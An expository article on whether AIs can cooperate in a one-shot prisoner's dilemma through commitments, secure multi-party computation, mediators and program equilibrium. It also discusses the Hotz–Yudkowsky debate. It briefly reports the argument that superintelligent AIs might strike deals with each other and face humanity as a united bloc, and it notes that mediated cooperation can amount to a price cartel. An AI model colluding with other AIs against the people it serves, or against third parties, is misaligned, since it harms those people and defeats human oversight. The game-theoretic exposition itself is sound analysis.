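# Verifiable Commitments and the Prisoner's Dilemma between AIs Running under Secure Multi-Party Computation

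## The prisoner's dilemma, commitment and encrypted computation

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither defects than if both do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners and a prosecutor. Researchers have since used the game to model arms races, price wars and trade between strangers, and more recently dealings between autonomous AI systems.

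An AI is software, so another party can in principle read it, copy it, or run it under encryption. Some writers therefore argue that two AIs could each bind itself to cooperate and check that the other had done the same, whereas two people could only exchange promises. The argument draws on game theory and cryptography, which use the word "commitment" to mean different things.

### The game

The encyclopedia's simplest example involves no prison. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Suppose each values the cap in hand at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If they swap, each ends up with 2. If both keep their caps, each has 1. Someone who keeps a cap and receives the other has both, worth 3, and leaves the other player with 0. Handing over is cooperation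 and keeping is defection. For any two players A and B, with A's payoff first, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do or even know what B wants. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. If B cooperates with probability *q*, A gets an average of 2*q* by cooperating and 3*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q* by defecting, which is exactly 1 more for every value of *q*. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for B.

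A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. Neither of the outcomes in which only one player cooperates is an equilibrium, because the cooperator can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state the same result for any payoffs in which the lone defector gets the most, then mutual cooperators, then mutual defectors, and the lone cooperator the least.

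Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because a promise does not change the payoffs in the table. If A promises to cooperate and B believes it, B's best reply is still to defect and get 3.

Players who meet repeatedly can also sustain cooperation by answering a defection in one round with defection in later ones. Here the players meet only once, so they cannot retaliate this way.

### Binding an action

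In game theory, a commitment is a binding restriction that a player places on its own future actions before the game begins. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines it as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly, and calls a commitment credible when other actors believe it will hold. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the idea its modern form. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993), he quotes a line from his own earlier book, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". The standard example is a general who burns the bridges behind his own troops so that the enemy knows they cannot retreat. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) adds the condition that matters most for AIs, which is that such a move works only if undoing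 it is impossible or very costly.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a plain commitment to cooperate is useless to the player who makes it. The reason is clear in a two-stage model that *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) takes from the economist Ludovic Renou. Each player may first rule out some of its own actions, and then chooses among those that remain. If both players rule out defection, each gets 2. But either could have got 3 by keeping defection available and using it against an opponent who can no longer defect in response. The players therefore face the same dilemma when they choose their commitments, and mutual cooperation is still not an equilibrium.

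A conditional commitment does better. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Each could use the other's help, but the one who receives help first will have no reason to return it, so neither helps and both lose their harvests. With the payoffs above, the second mover defects whatever the first mover does, since 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 0. The first mover foresees this and defects too. Suppose instead that the second mover visibly commits in advance to copying the first mover's choice. The first mover can then expect 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. By giving up any chance of 3, the second mover raises its own payoff from 1 to 2.

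Hume's farmers act one after the other. When both players act at once, there is no earlier move to copy, so the condition has to refer to something else, such as the other player's commitment.

People usually bind themselves with outside help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments, assurance contracts and legal contracts as commitment devices, which are mechanisms that can enforce a commitment, and proposes either connecting AI agents to these or building new ones for them. In an escrow arrangement where the payoffs are sums of money, each player could deposit 2 with an agent who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects. Defecting would then yield 3 − 2 = 1 against a cooperator and 1 − 2 = −1 against a defector. Cooperating would still yield 2 and 0, so it would become the dominant choice, as it would with any deposit larger than 1. However, the escrow agent must be able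 to see who defected, and both players must trust it with the money. Cryptography is attractive here because it might replace some of that trust.

### Fixing a hidden value

Cryptographers use "commitment" more narrowly, for a scheme that lets a sender fix a value now and reveal it later. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, require the scheme to be hiding, meaning that the receiver learns nothing about the value before the sender reveals it, and binding, meaning that the sender cannot change the value after committing.

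The commitment scheme that needs the least computation uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string under a good hash function. The sender attaches a long random number to the value and publishes the hash of the two together. To reveal the value, the sender announces both the value and the number, and the receiver recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the published one.

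Suppose A applies this to the word "cooperate" and sends B the hash. The random number keeps B from learning the word yet. Without it, B could hash "cooperate" and "defect" and see which one matched. A can no longer claim to have written "defect", but A can still defect when the game begins.

A has broken no rule of the scheme. The hash fixed a word, which A can still reveal truthfully afterwards or keep secret. B needed a restriction on what A would do, and the hash did not provide one.

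A referee could combine the two senses of commitment by treating the revealed word as the player's move. That would bind both players, but each would have chosen its word without knowing the other's. They would be playing the original game again, and both would seal the word "defect".

Binding and hiding can differ in strength. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015), which brings cryptography into formal game theory, defines a scheme for committing to a single bit in which no key can open a commitment as the wrong bit. Hiding is weaker in this scheme because it holds only against a receiver with limited computing power. Neither property covers what the sender does outside the scheme.

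### Computing on hidden inputs

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several parties jointly compute a result from their private inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the early 1980s with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth.

Many MPC protocols are based on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces, called shares, that individually reveal nothing about it. For example, A's secret is 3 and B's is 4, and they want to know the total. They work modulo 11, using only the numbers 0 to 10 and subtracting 11 from any sum above 10. A picks 5 at random as one share of its secret and computes the other, 9, because 5 + 9 = 14 and 14 − 11 = 3. B splits 4 into 8 and 7 in the same way. Each player sends one share to each of two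 machines, and each machine adds the shares it receives.

| | First machine | Second machine | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's 3 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| Shares of B's 4 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Machine's own total | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The machines then publish 2 and 5, which add to 7, the right answer. The first machine has seen a 5 from A, but for every secret from 0 to 10, exactly one second share matches that 5, and all of these shares are equally likely. No amount of computing power would therefore let the machine work out A's secret from its own share. The secret is protected as long as the two machines do not pool their shares.

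Multiplication is harder. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of MPC protocols, explain that machines can add shares without exchanging any messages but must interact to multiply them. The usual technique starts from shares of two random numbers, unknown to either machine, and of their product. Let these be 6, 9 and 10, since 6 × 9 = 54, which is 10 modulo 11. To multiply 3 by 4, the machines publish only the gap between each input and its random partner: 3 − 6, which is 8 modulo 11, and 4 − 9, which is 6. The gaps reveal nothing, because the random numbers mask the inputs. The product of the inputs is then (6 + 8) × (9 + 6), and multiplying out the brackets gives

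10 + (8 × 9) + (6 × 6) + (8 × 6) = 166,

which is 1 modulo 11, as is 3 × 4 = 12. The first term is the prepared product, of which the machines hold shares. In the next two terms a public gap multiplies a shared number, which each machine can do on its own shares, and the last term is public. So the machines end up with shares of the answer, and neither has seen a 3 or a 4.

With addition and multiplication, the parties can compute any function that they can write as a fixed circuit of these operations. For example, if 1 stands for "cooperate" and 0 for "defect", the product of two players' entries is 1 only when both enter 1.

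MPC protocols have two main guarantees. The first is privacy, which means that no party learns more about another's input than the result reveals. The result can reveal a lot, though. If A enters 3 and the total is 7, A knows that B entered 4. If the result is instead the product of two entries that are each 0 or 1, a party that entered 1 learns the other's entry from the result, but a party that entered 0 sees 0 whatever the other entered. The second guarantee is correctness, which means that either honest parties get the right output or the protocol stops because it has detected cheating.

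Cryptographers make these promises exact by comparing the protocol with an imaginary one in which, as Evans and colleagues describe it, everyone privately gives their inputs to a completely trustworthy party, who computes the function and returns the results. A real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more against it than against the imaginary one. Even the trustworthy party would have to accept whatever inputs the players chose, so correctness means only that the machines computed the agreed function properly on those inputs.

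Protocols differ in how much dishonesty they can withstand. Some assume semi-honest parties, who follow the instructions but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. The addition above makes this assumption. If the second machine published 6 instead of 5, the total would come out as 8, and the first machine could not detect the error. Protocols for malicious parties, who may do anything, add checks, such as attaching authentication tags to the shares or requiring each party to prove that its messages follow the protocol. These checks require more computation.

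De Viti and colleagues distinguish protocols that need an honest majority from those that tolerate a dishonest majority, where half or more of the parties may cheat. The second kind generally stays secure even when all parties but one are dishonest. Two AIs that each run one machine always need the second kind, because one cheater is already half the group. They can still get privacy and correctness, but a malicious party can stop the protocol early, possibly after learning the result and before the other does.

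Adding parties can make secure computation more efficient. Danish farmers used MPC to auction contracts to grow sugar beet without revealing their costs to Danisco, the only company in the country that processed the crop. Evans and colleagues say this is widely considered the first commercial use of MPC. Danisco, the farmers' association and a team of researchers were the three parties to the computation, and having a third party let them use efficient methods based on secret sharing. Two AIs could also recruit outsiders, but they would have to trust that most of the group is honest.

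This body of theory also may not fully fit AI agents. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* that autonomous agents, especially those that communicate in free-form natural language, fall outside the threat models that cryptographers have worked with. An MPC protocol protects only the specified computation, not what the agents say or do alongside it.

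### Proofs, encrypted data and protected hardware

Four other tools come up in proposals for cooperation between AIs.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice knows how to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. She can prove this to Bob without revealing anything about which point has which colour.

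Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting it. The owner sends encrypted data to a second party, who computes on it without being able to read it and returns an encrypted result that only the owner can decrypt. Partially homomorphic schemes support only certain operations. Fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication, so they can compute any finite function. Craig Gentry proposed the first fully homomorphic scheme in 2009, about thirty years after cryptographers set the goal.

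A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor. The machine's owner can switch the machine off but should not be able to read or change the code and data inside that area while it runs. This protection depends on the chip's design and manufacturer, whereas secret sharing's protection depends on arithmetic and on the parties not pooling their shares.

Attestation is a signed statement by hardware about which code it is running. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected. A match shows which program is running, but they still have to analyse the program to find out how it will behave.

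## The argument in four premises, and why encryption alone is not enough

### The dispute between Hotz and Yudkowsky

In August 2023, George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the dangers of AI on YouTube. Hotz is a programmer who became known as a hacker and later founded a driver-assistance company. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to wipe out humanity. Towards the end of the debate, Yudkowsky said that two superintelligent AIs could find a way to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and Hotz disagreed.

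This mattered to both of their positions. Yudkowsky had argued that superintelligent AIs would make deals with one another instead of fighting, so people would face a united bloc of AIs. Hotz expected that AIs could never trust one another and would keep fighting each other.

Hotz published his side the next day under his online name, geohot, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He made five objections:

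- Each player wants to convince the other to cooperate and then defect, so both end up defecting.
- Two complex systems in the real world, with limited time to decide, cannot get around this. He is 99% sure.
- MIRI showed that cooperation is possible for "modal agents", a narrow class of programs that reason about one another in formal logic, and the result does not carry over to programs in general.
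- Practical AIs will be "inscrutable weight matrices", and he can't see how such systems would prove anything of this kind about each other.
- MIRI's result assumes that each program can read the other's source code, which is the last thing a negotiator would hand over.

Yudkowsky answered in the debate that superintelligent AIs would badly want a solution and would be clever enough to find one. That is a reason to expect them to try, but it doesn't describe a mechanism, and Hotz's objections are hard to assess without one.

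### The proposal for cryptographic commitment devices

Later that year, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argued in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that cryptography could supply the missing mechanism. They observed that research on cooperation between AIs often assumes either that the agents can credibly commit to running particular code or that they have a trusted central mediator to coordinate them. They proposed using secure multi-party computation, zero-knowledge proofs and smart contracts to let agents make credible commitments. Smart contracts are programs that can hold and pay out money. They run on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single one can alter it.

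The case against the trusted mediator comes from experience with blockchains. Whoever orders users' transactions can see pending trades before they take effect, simulate the results, and insert a trade just before or after someone else's, at that person's expense. A mediator between AIs would have similar opportunities. If agents ask a mediator to vouch for their parameters so that they don't have to reveal them to each other, an agent can bribe the mediator to vouch for false ones, and no other agent will be able to prove it.

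Commitment devices can build in integrity with cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as agreed, or enforce it by monitoring participants and penalising those who defect. When Sun and colleagues wrote, deployed systems relied mostly on penalties, because proofs added complexity and a great deal of computation. A penalty works only if it exceeds the gain from defecting. The escrow deposit of 2 deters defection in the game with the caps, but it would not if a rare opportunity offered a gain of 100. Sun and colleagues cite a case from April 2023 in which someone took $20 million by exploiting such a mismatch.

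They also warn that a perfectly credible commitment may act on false inputs, because an agent that cannot break the commitment device can still lie to it about the state of the world. Secure computation has the same gap, since correctness guarantees only that the output matches the inputs supplied, not that those inputs are true.

The work is a call for research, and its evidence comes from trading programs with large sums at stake. Those programs face real adversaries, so their success is informative, but it doesn't establish that two AIs would cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Showing that would require specifying what the AIs commit to and what makes the commitment binding.

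### The four premises

The argument for cooperation needs four premises.

1. *Conditional program.* There is a program that cooperates with suitable programs and defects against all others, such that two players who both submit it cooperate, and neither could gain by submitting something else.
2. *Verification.* Each side can check which program the other has submitted and how that program will behave.
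3. *Control.* Nobody can change a program after the check, and each program's output is the action that its player takes.
4. *Selection.* Out of all the programs they could submit, the agents choose matching cooperative ones.

If all four premises hold, both AIs submit a program of the right kind. Each program verifies that the other meets its condition and outputs "cooperate", so both AIs cooperate and each gets 2 instead of 1.

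Of the four premises, the conditional program has the best-developed theory. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, and *Program Equilibrium*, by van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, illustrates it with a program that begins "If his program is the same as mine, then I cooperate". It defects against any other program.

Each of the other premises can fail while that one holds. If verification fails, A can pass off a program that always defects as a copy of B's conditional one. If B believes A and cooperates, A gets 3. B knows A could do this, so it has no reason to trust what A shows it, and defects. If verification works but control fails, the two programs match and both output "cooperate", but A can then ignore the output and defect, again for 3. If only selection fails, each AI could submit the conditional program but submits one that always defects, because it expects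 the other to do the same. An AI that switched to the conditional program on its own would still get 1, because its program would find no match and defect.

The first three premises, conditional program, verification and control, therefore make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but not the only one. The fourth premise, selection, is needed to conclude that the AIs will reach this equilibrium rather than another.

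Hotz's objections apply to different premises. His point about modal agents and his doubt that any method could work for programs in general both concern the conditional program. Inscrutable weights and secret source code are problems for verification, and limited time makes both premises harder to meet. His opening objection, that each player wants to persuade the other and then defect, correctly describes the original game. It applies to the proposed mechanism only if an AI can still defect after the other has checked its program, and the control premise rules that out. He does not object to the selection premise, though it can fail even when everything he asks for is in place.

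### Putting the whole AI inside, or only a small program

The word "program" in these premises could mean the AI itself or a much smaller program that the AI writes for the occasion. These two arrangements have problems at different points.

In one arrangement, the whole AI runs inside the joint computation. The parties split the weights of both AIs into shares, run the networks on those shares, and receive the decisions as output. Each side then has to verify an entire neural network, so Hotz's objection about inscrutable weights applies in full. Encryption makes this harder by hiding A's weights from B. B can be sure that the machines correctly ran whatever network A entered, but it needs separate evidence of which network that was and a way to predict what it will do. The parties also have to compute every step of both networks on shares, exchanging messages for the multiplications.

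Running an AI inside the computation is attractive because the AI cannot look at the result and then act differently. But software is easy to copy. If A's owner keeps a copy of the AI outside and connects that copy to the bank account or the machinery, the AI inside no longer controls what happens.

In the other arrangement, each AI stays outside the computation and submits a few lines of code that, for example, cooperate if the other submission is identical and defect otherwise. Like someone signing a contract, the AI doesn't have to reveal what it wants or how it thinks. The other side only needs to understand the submitted code. This answers much of what Hotz said about weights and source code, because neither AI has to show its network to anyone or prove anything about it. A person could also submit a program this way.

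Moving the AI outside the joint computation makes verification far easier but control harder. The AI that wrote the program is still running, with its own goals and its own access to the world, and after the computation outputs "cooperate", it has a strong incentive to defect if it can. The parties therefore need something that ties the small program's output to the actions of the large AI that wrote it.

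### A mediator that recommends

Secure computation provides privacy and correctness. Neither amounts to control, and an early result that joined cryptography to game theory shows why this matters.

In 1974, Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium, which showed that a mediator can help players even if it has no power over them. The mediator draws a pair of moves at random from a distribution that both players know, and privately recommends to each player its own move. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by disobeying, given what its recommendation reveals about the other's.

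The game of chicken is the usual example. Two players each either yield or dare, with these payoffs:

| | B yields | B dares |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A dares** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without a mediator, the game has three equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and gets 5 while the other yields and gets 1. In the third, each player tosses a coin and gets 2.5 on average. Suppose a mediator instead picks mutual yielding, A daring alone, or B daring alone with equal probability, and tells each player only its own move. If A hears "dare", it knows B heard "yield", so obeying gives A 5 and yielding would give it 4. If A hears "yield", B is equally likely to have heard either word. Yielding then gives A an average of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and daring gives (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so A gains nothing by disobeying. Each player averages 10/3, or about 3.33, which is more than the 3 they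 would average by taking turns daring.

Privacy is essential to this. If A heard "yield" and also learned that B had heard "yield", A would dare and take 5.

*A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) proved that two players can do without the mediator. For any correlated equilibrium of a two-player game, the players can run a secure protocol beforehand and reach an equilibrium with the same payoffs. The result assumes that secure two-party protocols exist and that the players have limited computing power. The second assumption is needed because Imre Bárány had shown that two players with unlimited computing power cannot in general replace the mediator just by talking. His own method for replacing the mediator needed at least four participants.

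Their protocol for chicken starts from the public list of three pairs of moves. One player, the preparer, shuffles the list, encrypts each move separately and sends the result to the other player, the chooser. The chooser picks one encrypted pair at random, without being able to read it. It scrambles the encryption of the preparer's move, so that the preparer can't recognise which entry it came from, and adds a secret random number to its own still-encrypted move. It sends both back, and the preparer decrypts them. The preparer can now read its own move, but it can't work out the chooser's move from the masked number. It returns that number to the chooser, which subtracts the random number to find its own move. Each player now knows its own move from the same randomly chosen pair.

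This version assumes that both players follow the instructions. To handle players who might not, Dodis and colleagues add zero-knowledge proofs that each step was done correctly, and they reduce the whole exchange to five messages.

A player might also stop halfway, perhaps after learning its own move. This is an awkward problem in cryptography, but in a game the players still have to choose moves, so the other player can respond. In Dodis and colleagues' solution, the other player holds the cheat to the lowest payoff it can force. In chicken it does this by daring, which leaves the cheat with at most 1. A player told to yield expects 2.5 if it continues, and one told to dare expects 5, so stopping early would lower its expected payoff.

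The punishment may be an empty threat, one the punisher would rather not carry out when the time comes. Dodis and colleagues thought they could avoid empty threats in most cases of interest. *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk* (Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen) later proved that for some two-player games, no cryptographic protocol can replace the mediator without empty threats.

### Why recommendations fail in the prisoner's dilemma

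The theorem holds for the prisoner's dilemma too, but there it achieves nothing, because a mediator who only recommends is useless in that game. Let *w* be the probability that the mediator recommends cooperation to both players, and *x* the probability that it recommends cooperation to A and defection to B. These are the cases in which A hears "cooperate". Using the payoffs of the game with the caps, they contribute

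2*w* + 0*x*

to A's expected payoff if A obeys, and

3*w* + 1*x*

if A defects instead. Disobeying therefore gains A exactly *w* + *x*. A correlated equilibrium cannot leave A any such gain, so *w* + *x* must be zero, which means that the mediator never recommends cooperation to A. The same calculation applies to B. The only correlated equilibrium is the one in which both players always defect, and a secure protocol that reproduces it gives each of them 1, as before. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg (2026), in *Delegation in Strategic Environments and Equilibrium Uniqueness*, note that this is true of every game in which each player has a dominant action.

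Two AIs could submit matching programs to a flawless MPC protocol that keeps their inputs private, computes the function correctly and tells each of them to cooperate. Each would still gain 1 by defecting. Dodis and colleagues wrote that cryptography cannot "enforce" honest behaviour in such a setting, because even a player caught cheating in the protocol is free to choose the most profitable move afterwards. Their remedy is to punish the cheat, but that doesn't help here. The worst B can do to A is defect, which holds A to a payoff of 1, and B was going to defect anyway.

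In some games, it helps if the players bind themselves to obey before they hear any recommendation. Sun and colleagues give the example of two drivers at a crossing, each of whom can go fast, go with caution or stop. Two thirds of the time, the signal is for one driver to go fast and the other to stop, with payoffs of 7 and 2 respectively. The rest of the time, it is for one to go with caution and the other to stop, with payoffs of 6 and 2. Each driver is equally likely to be the one who goes. A driver whose signal is "caution" knows that the other will stop, and so would get 7 rather than 6 by going fast. The signal is therefore not a correlated equilibrium. But a driver who always obeys averages 4.33, while one who ignores the signal and makes the same choice every time averages at most 4, by always going fast. Each driver would therefore agree in advance to be bound.

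Game theorists call this a coarse correlated equilibrium. Sun and colleagues point out that the theory assumes the cars are bound to obey the mediator, and that in practice something has to enforce this. They suggest a device that reduces a car's payoff by more than 1 whenever the car disobeys. The mediator also has to be honest, since a car that bribed it could get a payoff of 7 every time.

Even advance binding fails in the prisoner's dilemma if a player can decline it without consequence. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg describe the coarse correlated equilibrium in terms of a weak intermediary, which plays for those who delegate to it but cannot respond when someone opts out. Suppose the intermediary would cooperate for both players. If A opts out and defects, the intermediary still cooperates for B, and A gets 3. B has the same incentive, so both opt out. In general, a player who opts out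 and always defects gains 1 whenever the intermediary would have cooperated for it, so mutual defection is again the only equilibrium.

### A mediator that acts

The players need a mediator that can act for them and that treats a player differently depending on whether the other has also delegated. Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz developed the theory of such mediators in work published in 2009. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) adopts their definition, in which the mediator has a fixed joint strategy for every group of players who might delegate to it. With two players, the groups are A and B together, A alone, and B alone. Delegation is voluntary, so a player can always choose to play for itself.

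For the prisoner's dilemma the right rule is simple. If both players delegate, the mediator cooperates for both. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that one. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, present the rule as a contract that the mediator offers to the players, which adds a third action to the original two. With the payoffs of the game with the caps, the enlarged game is:

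| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

The four cells at the top left are the original game. When A delegates and B plays for itself, the mediator defects for A, so the first two entries in the bottom row repeat the row above. The new entry is at the bottom right, where both have delegated and the mediator cooperates for both.

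If B cooperates, A gets 3 by delegating or defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by delegating or defecting and 0 by cooperating. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating, 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Delegating therefore weakly dominates defecting, since it is never worse and is better when B also delegates, and it strictly dominates cooperating. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for B. Mutual delegation is an equilibrium in which each player gets 2. Neither player can gain by switching to defection, because the mediator would then defect on the other player's behalf.

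Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that the result is stronger than an ordinary equilibrium. Neither player can do better than delegate, whatever the other does, and no joint plan is better for both than mutual delegation. To achieve this, the mediator needs information only about who has delegated, not about the moves players make for themselves. They argue that the prisoner's dilemma is, in a sense, the only game where so little information is enough for a result this strong.

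Mutual defection without delegation is still an equilibrium. If B defects, A gets 1 whether it defects or delegates, so it cannot gain by switching, and the same holds for B. Narahari (2012), in *Correlated Strategies and Correlated Equilibrium*, makes the same point about a version of this contract. The equilibrium is weaker than before, though, because defecting is no longer a dominant choice. If A thinks B will delegate with probability *d* and otherwise defect, delegating gives A an average of 2*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + *d*, while defecting gives it 1. Any chance that B will delegate therefore makes delegating the better choice for A, provided that delegating does not itself reduce A's payoff.

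Offering more contracts can make it harder to select an equilibrium. Narahari uses a game in which a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 instead of 3. He adds a second contract under which, if both players sign it, a coin toss decides which of them defects while the other cooperates. Each then averages 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But if the players sign different contracts, both defect and get 1. Signing the first contract is therefore no longer a dominant choice, and the game now has several equilibria, with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 for each player. In another equilibrium, each player signs the first contract with probability two thirds and the second with probability one third. Each then averages 5/3, less than they would get by agreeing on either contract.

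A contract can also be lopsided. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg explain that a mediator strong enough to punish a player who opts out can sustain any arrangement that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves. In the game with the caps, each player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting. Suppose the contract uses a coin flip to choose between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which only B cooperates, so that A averages 2.5 and B averages 1. B gains nothing by refusing, because the mediator would then defect for A and hold B to 1. Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg also worry about people outside the game. If the players are two sellers and cooperation means keeping prices high, a mediator that helps them cooperate is running a cartel. They count delegation to AI agents among the technologies that could make this easier.

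Agents may also refuse to sign a contract once it is written. Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator alongside learning agents in several games. When they trained it only to maximise the players' total payoff, agents sometimes refused to delegate, because the mediator's objective conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit those who had delegated. The researchers got better results by adding constraints that made the mediator account for each agent's incentives.

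The acting mediator fits the four premises closely. Its contract is the conditional program. The players verify it by satisfying themselves that the mediator will follow the contract, and they select it by deciding to delegate. Control holds because the mediator moves for any agent that has delegated, so, as Ivanov and colleagues state, an agent cannot deviate while pretending to commit.

Secure computation could easily compute the mediator's decision. If each AI enters 1 to delegate and 0 to refuse, a single multiplication on shares determines whether to cooperate. But in the game with the caps, somebody still has to hand over a cap. If the machines can only output the result, they are a mediator that recommends, and each AI gains 1 by keeping its cap. They become a mediator that acts only if the AIs have first given up the power to move their own caps and the machines have acquired it,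 and encryption alone can't transfer that power.

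## Programs that cooperate only with cooperators

Like a plain commitment to cooperate, a program that always cooperates earns 0 against a program that always defects, and it gives the other player no reason to cooperate. The conditional program premise therefore requires a program whose action depends on the program it faces.

Researchers have worked out several ways to write a program that cooperates only with cooperators. The program can compare the other program's text with its own, search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, or run the other program and copy what it does.

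### Comparing the text

In Tennenholtz's 2004 model, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning a pair of programs where neither player can raise its payoff by changing only its own program.

The exact-copy program cooperates with programs identical to itself and defects against all others. To make the comparison, it needs its own source code. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, explains that the players can either supply the code as an extra input or write a quine, a program that reproduces its own source code. He traces the exact-copy idea to Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz.

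Suppose B submits the exact-copy program. A's options include these:

| A submits | A's action | B's action | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact-copy program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| A program that always cooperates | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| A program that always defects | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| A program that tosses a coin | Either | Defect | 0.5 on average |
| The exact-copy program with a comment added | Defect | Defect | 1 |

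If A submits anything other than the exact copy, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Submitting the copy gives A 2, so A cannot gain by deviating. The same holds for B, so mutual cooperation is a program equilibrium. In the original game, A could switch to defecting without affecting B's action, but here A can only switch by changing its program, which makes B's program defect.

The last row of the table shows the weakness of this method, which is that a comment is enough to make both programs defect even though it has no effect on what a program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls such equilibria extremely fragile, because someone from a different community could easily write a slightly different version of the same program. This is a serious problem for programs written independently. It matters less for two AIs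 that can talk first, since they can write a short program for the occasion and agree on its exact text.

### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows how much conditional commitments can achieve in general. In its model, each player chooses a commitment device, such as a program, a contract, a newspaper advertisement or a lawyer. Each device has a fixed response to every device the other player might choose.

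A device should respond to the other device, not to the action that the other device produces. Suppose two shops both advertise that they will undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. Similarly, if both players in the prisoner's dilemma commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit, and nothing determines which one happens. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome fits. The exact-copy program avoids these problems because it responds only to the other program's text, which is already fixed.

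A device can also cooperate with devices that are not exact copies of it. Kalai and colleagues describe a divorcing couple whose negotiation has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one, and the lawyers know one another's types. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better, just as delegating to the mediator was under Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's contract.

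The theorem applies to any game with two players and finitely many actions. For each such game, a single set of devices lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any average payoffs that the game's outcomes allow, as long as each player gets at least the amount the other could hold it to. In the game with the caps, that amount is 1, so mutual cooperation, which gives each player 2, qualifies, as do many unequal splits. The devices are also voluntary, meaning that each player can still play the original game without committing to anything.

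The proof constructs the devices. Each player submits a plan, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If the two plans are identical, the devices carry out the plan; otherwise, each device plays its owner's fallback action. In the game with the caps, both players could submit the plan "both cooperate" with "defect" as the fallback. The devices then behave much like exact-copy programs, except that they compare only the plans.

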